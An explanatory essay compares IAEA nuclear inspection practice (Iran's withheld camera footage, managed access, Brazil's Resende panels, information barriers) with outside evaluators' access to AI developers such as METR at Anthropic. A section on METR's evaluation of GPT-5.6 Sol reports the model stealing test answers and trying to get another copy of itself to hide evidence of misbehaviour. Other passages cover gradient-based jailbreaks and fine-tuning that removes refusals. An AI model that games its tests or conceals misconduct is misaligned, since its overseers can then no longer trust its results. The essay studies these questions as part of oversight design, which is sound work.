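Iran did this in 2021. Under a 2015 deal with six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, it had accepted more monitoring than its safeguards agreement required, including cameras in the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's parliament responded in December 2020 with a law that would end the extra monitoring unless the sanctions were lifted.

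Two days before the law took effect on 23 February 2021, Grossi negotiated a stopgap. The cameras would run for up to three more months, but the IAEA would not see what they recorded. Iran's foreign minister said the daily and weekly handover of recordings would stop (DW, *Iran stops sharing nuclear site footage*, 2021). Iran promised to save the footage and hand it over if the United States lifted the sanctions, according to the United States Institute of Peace. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali-Akbar Salehi, announced on state television that Iran would otherwise delete the recordings and take down the cameras (IRNA, *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months*, 2021).

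Like paragraph 8's provision for drawings, this arrangement kept the records on the inspected party's premises, but it did not give the IAEA the right to examine them. The IAEA had a decent reason to accept it, because if the cameras had stopped in February, there would have been no footage to review later, even if the diplomats had succeeded.

The arrangement soon began to fail. In May, Iran and the IAEA extended it by one month, to 24 June. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), Grossi wrote to Salehi on 17 June to ask what would happen after that date, and by 25 June he had received no reply.

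On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged the cameras at a workshop near the city of Karaj. Iran took them down and did not let the IAEA examine them until 4 September. One camera's data storage unit was missing. Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Grossi doubted it had simply vanished. Encryption and digital signatures make a recording hard to read or forge, but they do not stop somebody from removing it.

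Elsewhere the cameras needed servicing, which Iran refused to allow for a time. Arms Control Today's *Iran Avoids IAEA Censure* quotes Grossi's September report that this was "seriously compromising" the IAEA's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. A few days later Iran agreed to let inspectors service the equipment and install new storage media. The used media stayed in Iran under joint seals, so neither side could open them unnoticed. Even so, Grossi told the Board that the IAEA's confidence in its continuity of knowledge had recently fallen significantly further (UN News' *IAEA strikes deal with Iran on monitoring of nuclear programme* (2021)).

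Karaj went without a working IAEA camera for nearly six months. That November, diplomats told the Wall Street Journal that work there had resumed in August and that Iran had since made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges. In December Iran accepted new cameras at Karaj, again on condition that the IAEA would not see the images until sanctions ended, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN can’t see images from cameras at nuclear site*. In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over unexplained traces of uranium, Iran removed 27 cameras.

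The main sanctions never ended, and by 2025 the IAEA had still not been able to watch the recordings. It is unclear what has happened to the recordings since then. The IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows (the spinning tubes and their flexible joints), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this knowledge could not be restored. To count centrifuges, the IAEA would have to add up everything the workshops had made, and a six-month gap in the footage makes the total unreliable, however good the rest is.

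The damage was limited because ordinary inspections under the safeguards agreement continued. Inspectors still measured declared uranium and could estimate that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing began in June 2025. But they could not say how many centrifuges Iran might have put elsewhere to enrich it further.

Drawings and camera recordings carry different risks when they stay with the inspected party. If the IAEA loses access to a drawing for a year, it can inspect the building afterwards, but without the recording it can't observe what happened in a workshop in July 2021. Even a complete recording is less useful if it arrives late, because safeguards are supposed to detect diversion in time for governments to react.

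### Six METR employees inside Anthropic

AI companies also have both kinds of record. Model weights are like the drawings in that an evaluator can return next month and test the same weights again. Logs of what a model did during training, or of which alarms went off when it ran inside the company, are more like the recordings.

Evaluators increasingly want access to AI developers' logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by trying to corrupt its successor. Much of the relevant evidence is in the company's systems and in what its employees know, and the company can't easily send either to outside evaluators.

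On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets outsiders see a great deal and publish evidence and conclusions.

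EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six-member METR team company hardware, a workspace in its offices and the use of internal tools and systems, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) adds that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. These conversations matter because much of what people at the company know is not written down.

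Anthropic withholds a few categories of information that it defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged information (confidential dealings with its lawyers) and the architecture, or internal structure, of its models. It argues for withholding architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would be damaging, and the information usually has little to do with risk. If the architecture does turn out to be relevant, the team can get it with explicit internal approval.

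The team works under an enforceable contract, and METR separates it from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The separation limits what a careless conversation at METR could reveal, but it also means the team's six members have to understand one of the largest AI companies without asking colleagues for help on anything confidential.

Anthropic described three levels of access, with METR at the top:

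| Level | What the evaluator sees | Whether it needs approval to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow question | Yes |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | No, though Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Nearly what an employee sees | The same as at level 2 |

Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories. METR may state publicly what access and information it received, which gives it some protection against being refused a document it knows exists.

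The new terms go well beyond earlier practice. For 11 weeks between August and October, mostly before the announcement, a METR team studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. (Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as noted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).)

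Anthropic has also tried a much stricter form of custody. Research teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations between users and its model Claude, but never received the raw transcripts (Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*). This arrangement is sensible for strangers' private conversations but would be a poor way to investigate Anthropic itself, because the researchers presumably could not open a conversation to check whether its summary was fair.

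OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. They see only what OpenAI agrees a particular assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, whereas the METR team at Anthropic may see everything outside the excluded categories. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September.

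The default matters because an outsider often doesn't know what to ask for. An assessor given a list of agreed databases will probably never find a worrying database that isn't on the list.

### Rooms where evaluators could study the weights

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed secure reading rooms where evaluators could study a model's internal workings, after a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly through an employee of a firm with which Mistral had shared it. They expected developers to react to such leaks by giving auditors only black-box access. That would stop the leaks but make audits shallow, since most research on a model's internals requires at least its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output.

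The room is based on the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, that intelligence agencies use. Visitors hand over their phones and bags at the door. The walls block sound and radio signals, guards stand outside, and staff search regularly for hidden devices. Inside, auditors may do what they like with the model, but they can't carry a flash drive or even paper in or out.

A cheaper alternative is a locked-down laptop with no working ports that only connects the auditor to the company's computers. The company can watch for unusual activity and lock the machine remotely. In practice, a secure room might also rely on a connection to the company's computers, because a leading model needs racks of specialised chips, and running a cable to them is easier than moving them into the room.

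Either device leaves the auditor with only a screen and a keyboard, which is a strong defence against copying the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. Copying it by hand, with each byte written as two characters, would take almost 1,800 years at five characters a second. But an auditor could quickly memorise a training method. Secure rooms therefore protect weights far better than ideas, which may be why Anthropic withholds its architecture even from people it treats almost as employees.

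The proposal has gaps that its authors acknowledge. They did not estimate what the rooms would cost, or whether working in one would slow an auditor by 20 per cent or a factor of ten. Neither of their two examples of leaks, Mistral and Meta's LLaMA, came from an audit.

Lawyers have already used such a room at an AI company. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors suing it over copyright inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. Recording devices were forbidden. A company that can make this arrangement for people suing it can presumably do the same for evaluators it has invited.

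### Who should hold the records

The developer doesn't have to be the custodian. The evaluator could keep the records, or both could trust them to a neutral third party.

| Custodian | Theft | Withholding | Alteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | No new copy to steal | Easy, by refusing or ending access | Easy, unless the evaluator can recognise a changed record |
| Evaluator | A new copy, usually on a smaller organisation's computers | Hard once the record has arrived | Little motive, though the developer may allege it |
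| Neutral third party | A new copy, in a place that thieves may target if several developers use it | Hard if the parties agree in advance when to release it | Hard after the deposit, but the developer may alter the record beforehand |

The risk of theft is the best argument for leaving records with the developer. METR restricts which programs can run on its computers and encrypts some material so that only authorised devices can open it, but it has disclosed that it still had two near misses in 2026. Some of the material evaluators need is less dangerous to hold, however. When the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. A thief could do harm with those pages but could not use them to run a model.

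Records kept on the inspected party's premises can be altered by accident. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, were searching OpenAI's training data on virtual machines the company had provided. They told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the file names and folders that had made it useful. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had requested. An evaluator that keeps its notes on a company's hardware runs the same risk.

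Withholding is harder to prevent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a critical essay from the month before the terms appeared, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The contract and METR's right to describe its access make a quiet withdrawal more embarrassing, but they don't rule one out. The IAEA did not get the recordings from Iran, even though it had a treaty behind it and reported Iran's refusals to the whole Board. Joint seals didn't solve the problem either, because they let either side block the opening of the storage media.

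A third party could hold the records if the developer handed them over before any dispute began. Software companies already use escrow agents in a similar way. The agents keep a program's source code and release it to a customer if, for instance, the supplier goes bankrupt. For AI, Volkov and colleagues suggest that secure rooms could be in universities, though a university that hosted weights would need expensive chips and strong physical security.

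Logs would be much easier to deposit. A developer could encrypt each week's monitoring records so that only the evaluator had the key, and leave the file with a third party under agreed conditions for its release. A thief would then need both the file and the key. The developer could no longer delete deposited records after a dispute, but it could still omit an embarrassing entry before depositing the file.

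## Limiting what a visiting inspector or evaluator can see

An inspector who comes to read drawings kept in a sealed cabinet at the plant also walks past machines, computer screens and people at work. The state and the IAEA therefore have to agree on what the inspector may see on the way. AI developers similarly decide which version of a model an evaluator may use and how much of its inner workings the evaluator may examine.

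### The terms of managed access

Under Article 7 of the IAEA's model Additional Protocol, a state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets or information that could aid proliferation, or to meet safety and physical protection requirements. The arrangements must still allow the IAEA to obtain credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and to resolve any doubt about whether the state's declaration is correct and complete.

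A state can therefore hide a machine, but it must leave inspectors some way to answer the question they came to investigate. The article does not define credible assurance or specify who decides when the state and the inspectors disagree on site. A state can avoid some of these disputes by telling the IAEA in its declaration where it may want managed access.

### A visit, step by step

Before a visit, the IAEA sends written notice giving its reasons and listing what the inspectors will do. If it is following up an inconsistency, it normally gives the state a chance to explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. State officials may accompany the inspectors, provided they don't slow them down.

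Suppose a workshop makes centrifuge rotors at one end and a secret aircraft part at the other. Before the inspectors arrive, the staff could cover the aircraft part and mark out a route that stays at the rotor end. On that route, the inspectors could still look around, wipe surfaces to test for uranium particles, use radiation detectors and read production and shipping records. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty with its own managed access rules, lists further measures for protecting secrets, such as removing sensitive papers from offices, logging off computers and turning off displays that show data.

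If the state can't let inspectors into the workshop at all, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay. For example, it might bring the finished rotors to another building for inspectors to count. The state has this option only for outlying places such as workshops and research laboratories. It must provide access to buildings on a nuclear site, though it may still manage that access.

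Covers are a crude solution because inspectors can't tell what else is under them. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a guide for designers, accepts curtains and covers only where the operator can't protect the secret by keeping inspectors out of that location. It recommends a fixed route that passes the pipes inspectors need to see and avoids everything sensitive. Designers can help by putting sampling points within inspectors' reach. They can also keep the route free of clutter and portable equipment, because an inspector who sees an unfamiliar trolley beside a uranium pipe has to ask what it is for.

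### Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls

Enrichment plants raised this problem long before the Additional Protocol existed. A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the centre. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe many together into a cascade. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 and weapons typically need about 90 per cent, but the same machines can produce both. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated that enriching uranium to 3.5 per cent takes 63 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

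An inspector who stays outside the hall can weigh the cylinders that go in and out, but won't know if someone attaches another cylinder to the pipes inside. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official describes an early attempt to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands. The operator refused. The official explains that, from outside, the IAEA could not give assurance that uranium wasn't being diverted or enriched further than declared.

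Almelo belonged to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company, and the three governments disagreed about how much inspectors should see. Disputes of this kind had delayed a standard approach for over a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017). By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal for Almelo.

The project in Walker's title produced a compromise in the early 1980s. It brought together the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia, along with the IAEA and Euratom, which runs its own nuclear inspections in Europe. Under the compromise, called limited frequency unannounced access, inspectors may enter the cascade hall on dates that the operator can't predict, but only a few times a year, and the operator has up to two hours to let them in. According to the IAEA's glossary,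 the arrangement applies only to plants with a declared enrichment of 5 per cent or less. These are routine inspections under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the state doesn't need an Additional Protocol.

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives 4 to 14 visits a year, while Boyer gives 4 to 12 for plants below a certain capacity. The two hours give the operator time to cover a centrifuge that is open for repair, but are presumably too short for anyone to rebuild a rearranged cascade.

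In the hall, inspectors look for:

- equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium that the operator has not declared
- new pipes that connect cascades in series, so that the product of one becomes the feed of the next
- uranium above the declared enrichment, which they can detect with radiation measurements on the pipes or from particles on a cloth wipe

Inspectors compare the centrifuge hall with an album of reference photographs, which stays at the plant under the joint seal of the IAEA and the state. Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to verify the inside of a centrifuge, including its rotor and bearings. It does need to trace the pipes, so some plants run them visibly overhead, or below the floor under hatches that inspectors can open. This makes the layout somewhat less convenient for the operator but keeps the centrifuge's internal design, its most valuable secret,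 hidden from inspectors.

The rules also allow inspectors to take uranium samples from the hall, but operators seldom permit it, so inspectors rely on wipes and other sampling points.

How well a few visits work depends on how quickly an operator could cheat. The IAEA aims to detect the production of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for one bomb, within a month. If four visits a year fall on random dates, the chance that at least one falls within a given 30 days is 29 per cent. With 14 visits it is 70 per cent. But an operator may need longer. Boyer estimated that Iran's Natanz plant, as it stood in 2014, would have taken 117 days to turn its low-enriched uranium into that amount. The chance of at least one visit during that time is 79 per cent with four random visits a year and over 99 per cent with 14. A bigger plant could finish sooner and would be more likely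 to avoid a visit, though inspectors might still detect the cheating afterwards from particles on the walls.

The approach is weaker against an operator who secretly feeds in extra uranium and enriches it only to the declared level. If the operator disconnects the extra cylinder before the next visit, the pipes and particles look normal. A hidden plant elsewhere could then finish the enrichment. The IAEA's guide acknowledges weaknesses in the original approach and describes later additions, including instruments that measure the flow and enrichment of gas in the pipes.

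### The panels at Resende

The two-hour rule was part of the trouble at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro, where Brazil built an enrichment plant with centrifuges designed by its navy. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil feared two hours would not be enough to hide the proprietary parts from foreign inspectors. Brazil said its centrifuges had two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one, and that this gave it a commercial advantage. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reports that Brazil also claimed its equipment was up to 30 per cent more efficient than earlier technology.

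Inspectors who visited in early 2004 found parts of the plant and its equipment covered. Brazil offered to let them test the area around the plant and the uranium entering and leaving it. During a visit in April, Brazil let them monitor deliveries and shipments but did not let them see many of the centrifuge components, the Arms Control Association reported. This put the IAEA back in much the same position as at Almelo.

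In October Brazil announced that it would show inspectors the pipes and valves but keep other components behind panels. Three inspectors spent a day at the plant on 19 October. In Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004), the head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the inspectors would be able to tell whether the plant matched the design information Brazil had sent before construction. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the inspectors returned on 16 November to confirm what Brazil had told them about its next steps. Later that month Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, confirmed an agreement in principle, according to MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004).

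According to Squassoni and Fite, the compromise let Brazil keep hiding the bearings in the first module of four cascades. For later modules, Brazil had to redesign the casings, presumably so that they would conceal the bearings without a panel. The plan also included extra seals or cameras where gas enters and leaves the cascades. Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

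Inspectors could see the pipes and valves, so they could look for undeclared connections and check that the cascades were arranged as declared. They could also weigh the uranium entering and leaving and measure its enrichment. Durst and colleagues say bearings are among the parts the IAEA doesn't need to see at all, so the agency lost very little information relevant to its main question.

The IAEA probably gave up more of its ability to check the plant's capacity. At some plants it compares the declared output with the amount of enrichment the machines were designed to do. If it can't examine the machines, it depends more on the operator's figure for their efficiency, and an operator who understated that figure could hide spare capacity. The extra seals and cameras would be the main defence, because spare capacity is useless for a secret programme unless someone can move uranium in and out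 unnoticed.

The panels also hid whether Brazil had developed the centrifuge design itself or obtained it from someone else. Squassoni and Fite mention persistent rumours that Brazil had covertly obtained a design from Urenco or Pakistan. The design's origin mattered less to the IAEA, whose job was to account for uranium, than to governments that were then trying to trace A. Q. Khan's customers.

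The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued more critically that the IAEA had a long history of protecting commercial secrets, and that the screen would make inspectors' jobs harder, if not impossible. "Impossible" may have been fair if inspectors could only watch the doors, as in April, but it is hard to defend once they could follow the pipes.

### Levels of access to an AI model

Unlike Brazil at Resende, AI developers often most want to hide the parts that evaluators most need to see. The weights, for example, would be extremely useful to an evaluator, but they are what a developer least wants to share. Most evaluators connect to a model remotely, so the developer limits what they see by choosing what the connection allows.

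| Access | What an evaluator can test | What could leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box queries | Whether the model gives dangerous answers or completes a task | What an unreleased model can do, and answers that a rival could use as training data |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous instructions, or use of this version by a thief who steals the key |
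| Visible reasoning | Whether the model recognises a test, cheats or holds back | Reasoning that a rival could use as training data |
| Internal states | Whether the model contains information that its answers don't show | Details of the architecture and, with the wrong kind of data, the weights |
| Fine-tuning | Whether a little more training brings back a suppressed ability | Training settings, and access to a more dangerous version |
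| Full weights | Any of the above that the evaluator has the tools and computers to run | The whole model |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and what it found | Training methods, data sources and known weaknesses |

Internal states are the numbers a model computes on the way from a question to an answer. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. The rows are not strictly ordered from less access to more, because someone with the full weights still wouldn't know what data the developer used or which worrying test results it had already seen.

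By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models intended for release. In some cases it has also agreed not to retain data from the assessors' tests, which helps keep their test questions secret from OpenAI.

### The case against black-box audits

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls this claim unsubstantiated and argues nearly the opposite.

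A model accepts far more possible prompts than anyone could try, so queries can easily miss a rare failure. Suppose it gives a catastrophic answer to one prompt in 100,000. An evaluator who tries 10,000 random prompts has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing that answer, but a model that receives a million such prompts a day will give it about ten times a day. Evaluators don't choose prompts at random, so their results depend on how well they guess which prompts will cause failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

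Access to a model's internals makes it more efficient to search for prompts that produce forbidden answers, because an evaluator can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards one. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were secret, by using this method on open models and then trying the results on the closed ones. This weakens the case for access a little, because an outsider can sometimes use another model's gradients instead. But doing so would miss an attack that depends on a peculiarity of the secret model.

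Internal states may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues describe a model that flatters its users' political opinions. An evaluator limited to queries can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to internal states, the evaluator can train a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user is liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, though a better classifier might succeed. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect.

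An evaluator who can fine-tune a model can test how easily its refusals can be removed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but several experiments have shown that further training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo this. An evaluator who can only send queries may therefore judge a model harmless when a thief with the weights could quickly recover its dangerous abilities.

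A developer's documents save evaluators time and help them find problems. If an evaluator knows which tests the developer has already run, it can run different ones. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked and that would have been difficult to discover from a model's answers.

To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that evaluators run their tools on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. An evaluator could build a test on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one. Some apparently harmless outputs would still let a skilled evaluator reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure for a developer to object to a request and for somebody to settle the dispute. Article 7 provides no such procedure for nuclear inspections. They also suggest secure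 rooms at the developer's offices, and cite the IAEA's on-site inspectors as a precedent.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that queries carry less risk than deeper access, work on any kind of model and are easy to repeat. The minimum could still often be too little, and the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its boldest claim is that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.

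### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a useful test of these arguments, because METR had more than black-box access and still could not get a reliable measurement. METR could query the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its protections, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding agent, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. The list of what OpenAI provided does not include access to internal states, fine-tuning or weights.

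METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, using a collection of software tasks and an estimate of how long each takes a skilled person. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts:

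| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

When a model steals the answer, counting the attempt as a failure can underestimate its ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, so METR could rule out very little with the remaining data.

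METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond others in software and research, and that it would not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An inspector who can't enter a workshop and accepts shipping records instead is in a similar position, because the inspected party supplies the substitute evidence. OpenAI also had to approve METR's text before publication.

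Deeper access alone would not have solved the scoring problem. METR could already see that the model was cheating, and access to the full weights would not have settled whether a stolen answer should count. Fine-tuning the model to follow the rules and then repeating the tasks might have helped, but the training might also have changed the model's abilities or taught it to cheat less visibly.

The evaluation supports Casper and colleagues more strongly on whether the model is trustworthy. METR focused on capabilities but also noticed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice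 something worse. It partly credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its practice of not training the model on what its reasoning says, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions.

One consequence of that reassurance is that METR may become more worried if a later model misbehaves much less, because the model could have become honest or could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator can't tell which by querying the finished model. METR says an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out, and four months later its team at Anthropic had roughly that kind of access.

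## Instruments that give a verdict and hide the measurement

The panels at Resende worked because inspectors didn't need to see the parts behind them. Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect without exposing secrets, because the radiation that shows a sealed container holds weapon plutonium also reveals how much plutonium there is and its mix of isotopes. A neutron image would also reveal the plutonium's shape. An information barrier is equipment that takes such a measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result, often a green or red light.

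American laboratories began working on information barriers in the late 1980s. The IAEA took part in some of this disarmament research, but information barriers are not part of routine safeguards practice. In ordinary inspections, the IAEA measures civilian material and reads the numbers.

### The Trilateral Initiative

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia both had plutonium from weapons they no longer wanted. In 1993 the United States had offered to place two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards, but it could withdraw them at will. In 1996 the two countries and the IAEA started the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to put such material under permanent monitoring, even while it was still in the form of weapon parts.

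Shea, who ran the IAEA's side of the project, describes its early choices in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The most ambitious plan would have had inspectors follow each warhead from the moment it left its missile. The partners settled on an easier plan, accepting secret weapon parts without trying to establish that they were weapon parts. A green light would therefore mean only that a container held a good deal of weapon-grade plutonium, not that anyone had dismantled a warhead.

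The experts first looked for an instrument that inspectors could use freely because it was incapable of picking up anything secret. They found none, and turned to ordinary, revealing instruments behind a barrier. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three attributes, or properties, that the partners agreed to check:

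- The container holds plutonium.
- The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The ratio distinguishes weapon-grade plutonium from plutonium in spent power-reactor fuel, which has usually been in a reactor longer and contains more plutonium-240. In 2001 the partners had not yet set the mass threshold and expected it to differ from site to site. The instrument that Russian scientists later completed used a threshold of 2 kg, according to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

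A gamma-ray detector identifies the plutonium isotopes by the energies of their gamma rays and measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Plutonium-240 also splits spontaneously, releasing small bursts of neutrons that a neutron counter can use to estimate its mass. If the counter finds 0.18 kg of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, the container holds 0.18 ÷ 0.06 = 3 kg of plutonium-239, or about 3.2 kg of plutonium in all. The computer compares the ratio with the limit of 0.1 and the total mass with the 2 kg threshold, then shows the inspector a yes for each of the three attributes without displaying the measured ratio or mass.

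### Inside the barrier

The detectors and computers sit in shielded cabinets that block radio signals. The programs are on chips that nobody can rewrite, and the secret data exist only in memory that goes blank when the power fails. The operator has a few switches and no keyboard. One-way links carry the yes-or-no result out of the cabinet. If anyone breaks in, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power, which erases the data.

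The system also has an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the raw data from unclassified plutonium. The measuring equipment receives no signal indicating the mode, so it should behave the same way when inspectors cannot see the data.

American experts demonstrated a similar system to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos in August 2000. They measured two unclassified samples in open mode and then a real weapon component in secure mode. Finally they remeasured one of the unclassified samples, chosen by the Russians, in secure mode. This system checked six attributes, including the plutonium's age and whether the object was symmetrical.

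A barrier hides faults in the equipment as well as secrets. The two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in secure mode, which gave no diagnostic information, so the engineers lost a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested a private display that would show error codes to the host, the country that owns the item. Another one-way link would carry the codes to the host, to assure the inspector that the host wasn't tampering with the system while reading them.

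Calibration was also difficult. Inspectors like to test an instrument on samples that resemble what they will measure, but they could examine only unclassified samples, which might be quite unlike a weapon part.

### Why nobody used it

By November 2001 Russia and the United States had almost agreed on a model verification agreement. Shea blames the failure mostly on politics. A separate Russian–American agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away from the initiative, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. In September 2002 the partners declared the project a success, closed it and left each country to make its own arrangement with the IAEA, but neither country did.

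Their final report said they had found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job, though the Russian instrument wasn't finished yet. Its builders demonstrated it on several kilograms of plutonium to a Russian and American audience at Sarov in June 2009. Meanwhile, Russia had decided that its storage site at Mayak, where the partners had planned to start, would take only plutonium already converted into unclassified forms, so there was no secret shape left to protect. This shows that rival governments can agree on much of a design and that engineers can build it, but no inspector has used the instrument to check a host that had a reason to cheat.

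### Checking attributes or comparing with a template

The host can cheat an attribute check because it knows the thresholds. The United States has said publicly that 4 kg of plutonium is hypothetically enough for one nuclear explosive. If a warhead contains 4 kg and the threshold is 2 kg, the host can submit 2.1 kg and keep 1.9 kg. After three such containers, it has kept 5.7 kg, enough for another weapon, and the inspector has seen a green light for each container.

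The alternative is to compare the item with a template, a recorded "fingerprint" of an item that the inspector already trusts. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes an American system that identifies items from their gamma rays, using a fingerprint of only 16 numbers. Pantex, the American warhead plant, had used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in containers.

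| | Attribute check | Template comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Does the item have the agreed properties? | Does the item match the reference? |
| What the parties need beforehand | Properties and thresholds | A reference item that both accept as genuine |
| Cheating that may succeed | An item just above the thresholds | Any item, if the reference is false |
| Secret data between inspections | None | The fingerprint, or the reference item itself |

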